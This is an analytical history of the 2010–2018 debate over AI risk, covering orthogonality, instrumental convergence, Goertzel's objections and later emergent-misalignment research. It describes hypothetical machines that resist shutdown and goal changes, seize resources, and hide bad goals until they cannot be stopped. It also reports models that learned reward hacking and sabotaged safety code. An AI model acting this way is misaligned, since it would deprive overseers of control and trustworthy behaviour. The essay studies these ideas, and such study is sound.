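# How critics and advocates of AI risk misread each other on goals and intelligence, 2010–2018

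## What the advocates claimed about intelligence and goals

During the 2010s, scientists, philosophers and technologists argued publicly over whether advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. Much of the argument concerned superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought. No such system existed, so the two sides argued about what one would do and, above all, what goals it would have.

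The advocates argued that advanced AI poses a serious risk to humanity. The best known were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The critics disputed this argument, whatever they thought of AI's other harms. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher John Searle and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Ben Goertzel, who otherwise had little in common.

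Advocates did much of their writing on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded, and in academic journals. Critics more often wrote for magazines and for Edge.org, where the literary agent John Brockman published essays by scientists. The two sides met on Edge in November 2014. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had given a talk there, *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which described the fear of a machine takeover as a religious idea in technical language. Brockman's introduction mentioned Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, and invited replies of up to 500 words. Pinker and Russell both took part. A post from the same month on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, *Is AI a myth* (2014), described Lanier and Searle as part of a wave of prominent sceptics. Searle had just written on the subject in *The New York Review of Books*.

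Many critics attacked a view that the advocates did not hold, that a smarter machine will want to rule because intelligence brings a desire for power. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, answered this dominance argument by saying that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave much the same answer in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), writing that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination". The argument does not appear in the advocates' main papers, and Bostrom had rejected its central assumption years earlier. He wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2003, that a superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal, "with no desire whatsoever to revolt". The advocates' actual view is in two short papers, one by Steve Omohundro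 and one by Bostrom.

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro, an American computer scientist, developed the early form of the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued against the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, and he presented it in Memphis that March. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the reasoning step by step.

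He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. Once it is powerful enough, such a system can change its own software. It has a strong reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm improves everything it does afterwards. But a botched change that altered its goal would do lasting damage, judged by its current goal, so it also has a reason to study itself closely and write its goal down clearly.

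Omohundro next draws on economics. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids this kind of loss only if it acts as though it had a utility function, or objective, that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and picks the action with the highest expected number. Omohundro infers that self-improving systems will move towards acting this way, because they will look for such weaknesses in themselves and remove them.

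Omohundro's example is a chess robot. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it will resist. It will also guard its objective, because it would stop working towards chess if someone rewrote it. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the robot will try to acquire them, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts on the way. He told the Memphis audience that it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would do all this as a means to playing chess, without any wish to rule anybody.

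Omohundro allowed for exceptions in which a system might change its own objective, such as when the objective referred to its own stored contents or took up too much memory. A system might also adopt a taste for retaliation and show this to its rivals to deter them. His argument led him to recommend careful design, which he thought could prevent the harmful behaviour. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected audiences to work out how to build safe systems, but some listeners stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

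### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom combined Omohundro's idea with a claim about what goals a machine could have. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) begins with a warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them. Bostrom asks the reader to compare the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their brains are almost identical, and they are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds, however different they seem to us. He also borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would naturally find her attractive. Bostrom writes that an AI could be less human than the alien, because the alien evolved and probably cares about things like food and injury. As the blog Afflictor noted, he later adapted the passage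 for the magazine *Slate*, so the warning also reached readers outside academic philosophy.

Both of his theses depend on a distinction between two kinds of goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. For most people, earning money is largely instrumental, while a parent's concern for a child is usually final.

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from a graph with intelligence and goals on perpendicular axes, where possible agents occupy almost any point. He mentions a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

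Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals improve an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming smarter, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

Readers often connect the orthogonality thesis with the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sets the thesis beside Hume's remark that reason is the slave of passion. One objection to the thesis is that a very intelligent machine would presumably learn the truth about morality and, if moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, would end up behaving morally. If Hume was right, this objection fails, because the machine could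 know what is good without wanting to do it.

Bostrom welcomes this support but says his claim doesn't depend on it. Even if beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

John Danaher, a philosopher of law, disputed Bostrom's arguments in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He doubted that any desire could always override a real moral belief, because such a belief is supposed to give a decisive reason to act. He also thought that having accurate beliefs was part of being intelligent. Finally, he objected that Bostrom's suggestion about alien designs just restates the thesis, since it assumes that someone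 could build a system to pursue any goal. The last objection seems right, but Bostrom's other two arguments are harder to dismiss, because he is defending a claim about what is possible and needs only one of them to work.

### A machine that counts sand

One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He explains the reasoning mostly in general terms, but the details are easy to fill in.

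A machine counting the grains of sand on a beach is more likely to finish if no one shuts it down. This is true even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence, a point LeCun and Russell later argued over using the example of a coffee-fetching robot. But software can copy itself, so losing one copy may not matter as long as another with the same goal keeps running.

If the owners lose interest in sand and want the machine to count shells, the machine has a reason to prevent the change. It judges the change by its present goal, and a machine that counts shells would leave the sand alone. This applies only to final goals. The machine will readily change its instrumental goals as it learns, for instance by replacing tweezers with aerial photographs. Bostrom also describes cases where an agent might deliberately change a final goal, either to win the trust of others who can inspect its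 goals or because it has a final goal about what sort of agent to become.

Diggers, cameras and computers would also help with the count. Although the beach is finite, these resources would still be useful after the count was finished, because the machine could use them to check its answer. Bostrom makes this point in a footnote about a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use any spare resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Suppose the sand-counting machine's objective gives a correct count a value of 1 and anything else 0, and the machine assigns its figure a 99.9% probability of being correct. A recount that would raise this to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to the expected score. The gain is tiny, but nothing else affects the score, so recounting beats stopping unless the recount carries some risk to the count itself.

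Bostrom argues that the pull towards unlimited resources is strongest for a superintelligence that has advanced technology and no serious rivals. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot gather resources easily or that faces competitors as strong as itself. Where Bostrom's conditions do hold, people are a problem for the machine even though it feels no hostility towards them. They might switch it off or change its goal, and they are made of and depend on matter that it could use.

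### Qualifications that readers dropped

Bostrom hedged both theses, but later readers, both friendly and hostile, often repeated them without the hedges. Some of the advocates' own wording made that easy.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whether or not the ends are good. He considers a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and planning is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do. Danaher called this "a dubious definitional game", arguing that anyone really good at planning could not stay indifferent to future suffering on Tuesdays.

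Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, later turned the definition into an objection to the whole argument. They accept that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal. But they argue that a machine able to escape human control would need general intelligence of the human kind, and that human beings can reflect on their goals and revise them. On their reading, the argument for risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Their evidence is that people sometimes change their goals after reflection, which shows that a general intelligence can do so. To refute a claim about what is possible, they would have to show that every general intelligence must do so, which they do not.

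The orthogonality thesis also doesn't address how hard any of these machines would be to build. Bostrom explains in his fourth footnote that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, but that this does not make it "practically easy" to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Häggström (2020) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the possibility claim. The weak version requires only that, for nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal, there be some environment in which the two can coexist. The strong version requires them to be compatible in every environment, which makes it much easier to find a counterexample.

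Later accounts often leave out these limits. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) gives the thesis as "any combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible", and Müller and Cannon, who quote Bostrom's exact words, drop "more or less" when they write the thesis out as a premise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the paperclip scenario because it supposedly assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and objects that the two evolved together in living things. That may well be so, but it does not rule out other designs. A 2024 Quillette article on Bostrom's book glossed "orthogonal to" human goals as "at variance with" them, which turns a claim of independence into one of conflict.

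Bostrom is partly to blame. In a passage from his 2014 book quoted in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), he wrote that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", and reduced the qualifications to "with some caveats". In the 2012 paper, he also thought it simpler to build an AI that counts sand than one with human values, which is a separate claim that needs its own defence. Goertzel's 2010 objection concerned whether strange goals are likely as well as possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, complains that advocates' phrasing still blurs possibility and likelihood.

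Some accounts of instrumental convergence dropped the words "likely" or "many". A post on a Utrecht University site, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), took Omohundro to be claiming that for AIs of the kind we already have, goals "will always justify the means". *Large Language Model Alignment* lists instrumental goals that "any AI agents" are likely to pursue. Advocates had published some of the clear exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, for example, mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. But the Utrecht post's reading had some basis in the advocates' own wording. Omohundro had written of drives in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", and his talk covered "all the systems we have discussed at this conference", provided they became powerful enough. Bostrom wrote "almost any intelligent agent" in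 the sentence before his careful formulation.

The word "drive" probably caused more misunderstanding than any missing adverb. Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on his Self-Aware Systems site, explains that they are instrumental subgoals found in many kinds of system. But he also compared them to human drives, and most people associate the word with hunger or lust. In his sixth footnote, Bostrom warns that the term suggests an inner tug that willpower may sometimes resist. He says nobody would speak of a human "drive" to fill out a tax return, although most people fill one out for convergent instrumental reasons, since it keeps them out of trouble. A critic who had met the argument as a theory of "AI drives", illustrated with a sociopathic robot, could understandably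 have thought it was about machine instincts.

### What the argument for risk needs

Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the instrumental convergence thesis implies by itself that a superintelligence would cause harm. The orthogonality thesis rules out only the inference that a machine will be kind because it is highly intelligent. A superintelligence whose goal was to count grains of sand might do so without harming anyone. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine whose final goal really was human welfare would also protect itself and gather resources, but it would spend those resources on people.

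Danaher thought in 2012 that the danger rested on convergence alone. He argued that if orthogonality were false, machines would converge on final goals as well as on means. But he added that if they converged on moral beliefs, friendliness might be guaranteed. The orthogonality thesis is meant to rule out that possibility, so the argument for danger needs both orthogonality and convergence.

The case for AI risk also needs premises about capability. Danaher returned to the subject on Philosophical Disquisitions in 2014 and reconstructed the case from chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In his reconstruction, the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. It might have almost any final goal, and it would probably want resources. Human beings are made of useful resources and depend on many more. Therefore it could have both the power and a reason to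 do things that lead to human extinction. This conclusion is only about what could happen, and it would not follow for a machine that counts grains of sand if the machine had access only to a beach or was no more intelligent than its owners.

The argument also relies on premises about design. Builders might test the machine before releasing it, or give it good goals from the start. Bostrom's reply to the first suggestion is that behaving well during testing is itself a convergent instrumental goal, because a machine with bad final goals gains by hiding them until nobody can stop it. Danaher found this plausible but saw a drawback, since on that view no amount of reassuring evidence could settle the matter. The second suggestion requires solving value specification, the problem of stating which outcomes people want in a form a machine can use. A builder who solved that problem could accept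 both theses without worrying about the machine.

Philosophers have since examined these premises one at a time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) notes that a highly capable system may not have to be an agent with goals, though he expects people to build such agents because they are useful. He proves that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses, but that this often fails to predict what an agent will do, because one cannot rank many pairs of options by power without knowing the agent's final goal. The prediction improves for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is close to the case Bostrom had in mind. Tarsney says he does not know whether it will be hard to give machines the goals their builders intend.

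## Ben Goertzel's 2010 objection: possible goals and likely goals

Two years before Bostrom published the orthogonality thesis, Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, accused the institute's circle of treating a possible disaster as a likely one. He knew these people well, since the institute had helped fund OpenCog, his project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind, and he still advised the institute. When he had blogged about his work shortly before, readers influenced by the institute had filled the comments with hopes that it would fail. One of them compared building AGI without being certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

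What Goertzel called the "Scary Idea" is the claim that anyone who develops advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. He agreed that AGI was risky and that in the worst case it could kill everyone, but he rejected the claim that this was highly likely without a provably safe design. He even listed Bostrom among the thinkers who knew the institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea.

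He had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding the argument set out, so he assembled it himself from things he had often heard and read:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably drift away from them fast.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, in a "hard takeoff" that people would have little hope of stopping.
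4. Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed if the premises were true. He called the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible" but was more doubtful of the rest. Human values looked robust to him because they had changed often and already took many forms. He expected progress to be gradual up to the level of a very bright human, with no hard takeoff before then. He thought the odds of a takeoff ending well or badly depended on features of AGI that researchers would discover only by experimenting with early systems. He wanted to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their cognition, and use the results to decide what to do next.

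### Nobody builds a random mind

Goertzel criticized the random-mind premise in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a LessWrong exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. He recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of the institute gave in 2010 to a class he co-taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from "mind space" had effectively no chance of being friendly.

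Goertzel answered that this was irrelevant, because "nobody is advocating building a random mind". He and others proposed to give an AGI a friendly-looking set of goals and a roughly human-like design, and then to raise it carefully among people. Salamon, he said, fell back on the point that even a small risk of extinction calls for great caution. That point is reasonable, but it is much weaker than her original claim and would not justify telling a researcher that his success would kill everybody. Goertzel was paraphrasing from memory, and he added that he had had much the same argument with Yudkowsky and four others connected with the institute.

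Muehlhauser largely conceded the point. He said that people at the institute commonly held the Scary Idea, but that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least not to his satisfaction. He said he was trying to write one.

Other readers had defended the idea in 2010, in the LessWrong thread on Goertzel's post. One reader quoted with approval a comment calling it an obvious truth that mind-design space "contains every combination of intelligence and empathy". Somebody replied that it does, but that some of the weird combinations get much less weight. This reply summarized Goertzel's objection, but almost nobody discussed it. The discussion turned instead to a reader's claim that high intelligence requires empathy, because an AI that killed people would permanently lose the benefits of cooperating with them. Others answered that a superintelligence could get more out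 of people's atoms than out of their help.

The thread also contained a better defence. One commenter argued that the target is so small that anything short of a proof leaves almost no chance of hitting it. Another compared AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in whatever its makers have not tested. A sceptic replied that by this standard the "default" for every new program is to crash, which is why companies test programs before they sell them. The defenders answered that testing is itself dangerous if the system might take off during the test. They granted that engineers would aim at a friendly goal rather than pick one at random, but argued that they would miss. That is a claim about likelihood, and it needs evidence about how accurate the aim has to be.

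Kaj Sotala, who was working for the institute, tried to supply the missing argument in a 2012 draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. He quoted Goertzel's complaint about random minds, called it valid, and argued that even a carefully raised AGI of the kind Goertzel wanted would probably turn out unfriendly. People, he argued, cannot fully define the concepts in which they state their wishes. Their behaviour fits many versions of those concepts, so an AGI without human habits of learning would probably pick up a slightly different version. In his view, it might then act on the difference with catastrophic results, and its makers could not simply look inside and check. The argument depends on small errors in a concept leading to disaster, which Sotala asserted more than he showed, but it does address the plan Goertzel had proposed.

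One reader of the draft, a software developer, made a different argument against the intuition about random minds. He argued that random computer code almost always crashes and most of what survives runs in simple loops, so a mind drawn at random would probably not work at all. The AIs that worry people must function, improve themselves and avoid destroying themselves, so they would not be random. He then suggested, half seriously, that the simplest goal system meeting those conditions might protect all life, and called this "Greenpeace by default". He admitted that this was baseless speculation, and he thought the Scary Idea was too.

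### A goal that is merely "stupid"

The 2012 dialogue also contains a misunderstanding about the word "stupid". Goertzel imagined a superintelligence that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He accepted that it would be intelligent by his own working definition, achieving complex goals in complex environments, but still found the goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that "stupid" could not be the opposite of "intelligent" here, as either man had defined intelligence, and that he did not know what it meant.

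When pressed, Goertzel gave a rough definition. If someone built a highly intelligent system, let it interact freely with the world and let it revise its top-level goals in light of experience, it would be very unlikely to end up with the Mickey Mouse goal. He was describing the likely result of a particular process, but a commenter under the dialogue accused him of "the classic mistake" of thinking that any intelligence would avoid certain goals because they are stupid.

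The commenter had some excuse, because Goertzel had also said that his intuition was that a superintelligence with such a goal is "not possible". He reasoned that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would run partly on processes that no explicit goal governs, and its goals would drift. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and complained that the institute had none for the opposite view. He was making claims about both likelihood and possibility, and his critics answered only the claim about possibility.

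### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

People meant at least four different things when they called an AI's goals arbitrary. Both sides might have saved time by asking what the word meant.

| Claim | What it says | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | An intelligent agent with nearly any goal could exist | Bostrom in the orthogonality thesis; the "every combination" comment on LessWrong |
| Buildable | People who can build an AI could give it nearly any goal | Armstrong, in the later steps of his defence |
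| Random | The goal of a real AI will resemble a blind draw from all possible goals | Salamon, as Goertzel recalled her; the claim he attacked |
| Unpredictable | Nobody can tell beforehand what goal a real AI will have | Sotala, who thought an AI's concepts would be opaque; Goertzel, who thought this a reason to avoid confident forecasts |

An agent that could exist may still be one that nobody can build, and being able to build an AI with nearly any goal does not make the choice of goal random. A locksmith can cut a key of nearly any shape, but anyone who knows the lock can predict which shape the locksmith will cut. If nobody knows how a training process favours some goals over others, the resulting goal is hard to predict, even though the process may be strongly biased rather than random. Critics could also attack the thesis at different points. Richard Loosemore's charge that the dangerous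 design is incoherent bears on whether such a machine is possible, while Goertzel's main objection does not.

### Armstrong's defence and what it concedes

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom in Oxford, defended the orthogonality thesis at greater length and more technically than Bostrom had in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He began by saying that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He set aside exceptions much like Bostrom's, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, and argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

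Armstrong starts with agents that exist only in theory. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, will maximise any reward signal it is given. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines something like it designing a machine that could run in our world and would serve the same goal. If the designer succeeds, an intelligent agent with that goal can exist. Anyone who denies that such agents are possible for every goal has to say that, for some goals, even a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources must fail, and so must a human society that spends a million years trying. The argument puts a heavy burden of proof on people who deny the claim, though it falls short of proving it. To rule out such an agent, Goertzel's remark about the drawbacks of explicit goals would have to apply to every design the designer could think of.

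Armstrong next considers whether people could build these agents. If a design has an explicit objective, they can replace it with another. Neural networks and human beings have no explicit objective to replace, so Armstrong turns to the range of human motives, which runs from saints to serial killers and "instinctive accountants". He assumes that anyone able to build a human-level AI could build one with any goal that some human has had. To extend this to other goals, he points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. An engineer could combine the roles of gunman and victim in one system, with a simple monitor that measures progress towards the goal and a capable component that values its own survival and knows that the monitor can erase it. The system would then pursue anything the monitor can measure.

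Armstrong thought the thesis was most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence, because people would have to produce one through some process, such as repeated self-improvement, that might never reach certain goals. He argued that for all superintelligences to converge on a few goals, perhaps moral ones, as an opponent might claim, every designer with immoral goals would have to fail to prevent this, despite using every available trick. Armstrong also imagined an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions, and does so accurately. If a human-level AI with some goal could ask the Oracle which action would serve that goal best, the two together would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. This works only if an Oracle is possible and continues to do nothing but answer questions. Armstrong claimed that his arguments made the thesis more likely to be true of agents people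 could build, not that they proved it.

Armstrong briefly discussed practice early in the paper. He wrote that a specific team will build the first AIs with specific methods and purposes, and that their training "will likely focus on a narrow target in the space of goals". For designers, he wrote, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence will not supply good goals by itself. Goertzel could have agreed with all of this. Armstrong posted the paper on LessWrong before the journal printed it, so the forum that had argued about random minds could read one of Bostrom's colleagues saying that engineers do not pick goals at random.

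Danaher had not read Armstrong's paper when he returned to the thesis in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). Bostrom supposes that someone *could* program a superintelligence with stable and overwhelming final goals, and Danaher remarked in brackets that "the use of 'could be' is significant". Bostrom needs only that possibility to answer the objection that moral knowledge would change the machine's behaviour, but it does not show how probable a catastrophe is. Danaher recommended acting as if the thesis were true, since the objections to it are uncertain and the stakes are high.

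In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) focused on a similar phrase, "in principle". He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics allow in principle that a person's head will reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken devoted to the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about that. He argued that real AIs will grow from systems that people create, teach and talk to, so we should ask which goals that history makes likely. In his restatement of the argument for the Scary Idea, it is "[possible/highly probable]" that the AGIs we create will be indifferent to us. He granted that this was possible but said that nobody had shown it to be highly probable.

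By this time Goertzel no longer counted Bostrom among those who rejected the Scary Idea, and thought that *Superintelligence* presented it more rigorously than the institute ever had. He conceded that no sentence in the book says outright that ordinary AI research would probably kill everyone, but he thought the choice of topics and the chapter title "Is the default outcome doom?" suggested it. This is a fair comment on the book's tone, but Goertzel was criticising Bostrom for a claim he had carefully avoided making. The economist Bryan Caplan made Goertzel's point about likelihood more briefly in a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice, and said the argument needed a premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerous.

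### A thousand goals

An invented example shows how much the question of which goals are possible differs from the question of which are likely. Suppose that a superintelligence could have any of 1,000 goals and that only 10 of them are safe for people. If its goal were picked at random, the chance of a safe one would be 1%.

Now suppose that engineers train the system with a method that makes each safe goal 1,881 times as likely as each unsafe one. The safe goals then have a combined weight of 18,810 against 990 for the unsafe ones, so the chance of a safe outcome is 18,810 out of 19,800, or 95%. The orthogonality thesis is true in both cases, because all 1,000 goals remain compatible with superintelligence. It would still be true if this training method ruled out 900 of them, since another builder could use a different method.

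In these terms, Goertzel's complaint was that the institute quoted the 1% as though it described what engineers were likely to build. The commenters who spoke of a small target were claiming that no method short of a proof could multiply the odds by anything like 1,881. Neither side had data. The 95% in the example is not evidence that real training works that well, and even a 5% chance of extinction would be alarming.

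Training also can't favour one goal over another unless the two lead to different behaviour during training. Suppose that it eliminates every goal that produces bad behaviour during training, leaving the 10 safe goals and 40 unsafe ones that give a system reason to behave well until it has more power. If each of these 50 goals is equally likely, the chance that the system is safe is 20%. This argument again relies on counting goals, even though nobody has drawn a mind at random.

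### The counting argument after 2023

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined reasoning of this kind in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether trained models might become schemers, which pretend to share their trainers' aims in order to gain power later. He observed that very many goals would give a model a motive to pretend, whereas a model that does well honestly needs a fairly specific goal. If there are more ways to be a schemer, training may be more likely to produce one. Carlsmith did not trust a strict count and put more weight on a looser argument, that the large number of ways to end up with a schemer is a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

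In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions with a parallel argument about ordinary machine learning. For any set of training examples, vastly more functions fit those examples and fail on new ones than fit both. Counting would therefore lead us to expect neural networks to memorise their training data and learn nothing general, but in practice they usually generalise well. Belrose and Pope blamed the error on giving equal probability to every option on a list, which is the step that produced the 20% above. They also doubted that a trained network has a separate slot for its goal that could hold anything, an idea close to Goertzel's in 2012.

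Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal numerical settings, and far more of those settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. Counting settings instead of functions correctly predicts that networks generalise, so in Hubinger's view the overfitting example does not discredit counting arguments in general. His reply answers the overfitting analogy, but it also makes the argument for scheming harder to complete. Anyone making that argument now has to show that more settings produce schemers than honest models, and a list of possible goals cannot show that. The dispute was about how likely scheming is, and its outcome would not affect whether a scheming superintelligence is possible.

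### Traits that arrive together

Goertzel had asked in 2010 for experiments on early systems, and researchers have since run some that bear on likely goals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security holes and does not mention them. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or AI. The team then asked the retrained model questions unrelated to programming, and it wrote, among other things, that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

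In a control experiment, the team changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, and the same code produced no such effect. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would slip flawed code to an unsuspecting user, and that character had other bad traits.

Follow-up work found the effect elsewhere. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice and similar material and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They saw the effect even in models with only half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI traced it partly to patterns of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters, and found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed it. At Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues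 (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for its behaviour. When asked to work on code for safety research, the model tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the trainers told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways.

These results support Goertzel on one point. Training does not set each trait independently, and the human writing from which a model learns strongly influences which traits occur together. The results give less support to his optimism, since a few thousand narrow examples were enough to produce a whole set of bad traits that nobody had asked for. They do not weaken the orthogonality thesis, because another training method could still separate traits that one method links, and the change in Anthropic's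 instructions did separate some of them. If anything, GPT-4o before and after its extra training is a modest illustration of the thesis, because the two versions had broadly similar abilities but gave very different answers. Whether either version has a final goal is harder to determine. According to a footnote in Armstrong's paper, Owain Evans, later the senior author of the Betley study, was trying to define rigorously what counts as an agent with goals.

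## Richard Loosemore and Rob Bensinger, 2012–2015: would a smart machine misread its instructions?

Goertzel had asked whether a machine with a disastrous goal was likely. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State who had written with Goertzel, went further and called the advocates' best-known examples incoherent. In one, people tell a superintelligence to make humanity happy, and it connects everyone to a supply of dopamine, a brain chemical linked with pleasure. Loosemore thought a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would be too clever to misread the request so badly, and Pinker later made a similar criticism. Advocates answered that the machine might understand the request perfectly and connect everyone to the dopamine anyway.

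Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had already had much the same argument with Yudkowsky in 2006.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics journal, Hibbard (2001) looked for something better than the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Laws are always ambiguous, he wrote, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted instead to give machines something like love for all human beings. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a more powerful machine as the source of its rewards, so that it learned to do whatever made people happy. He warned against reducing its values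 to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was editing. By technical failure he meant code that runs as written but does not do what the programmers expected. He asked whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. A recogniser that had learned from pictures of smiling people might give smiley faces a high score too. Nobody would find out during development, when the machine could not yet make them in bulk, and by the time it could, it would be too powerful to correct.

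Hibbard objected on several public mailing lists in June 2006, in the thread *Re: Two draft papers*. He wrote that engineers who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that read expressions better than any human and that smiley faces would not fool. He added that Yudkowsky was attacking an old idea. In 2004 Hibbard had proposed that the machine should keep learning what people and their happiness look like, with human agreement as its reward. He put the objection more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard 2006), a web page that Yudkowsky had offered to cite in the chapter. There he wrote that Yudkowsky had assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy that "cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face".

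In his reply to the first email, Yudkowsky had written that nobody gives an AI its code to review and send back if the code does the wrong thing, because the AI "*is* the code". He used the story of a US Army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days. A far larger network trained on the same photographs would have made the same mistake.

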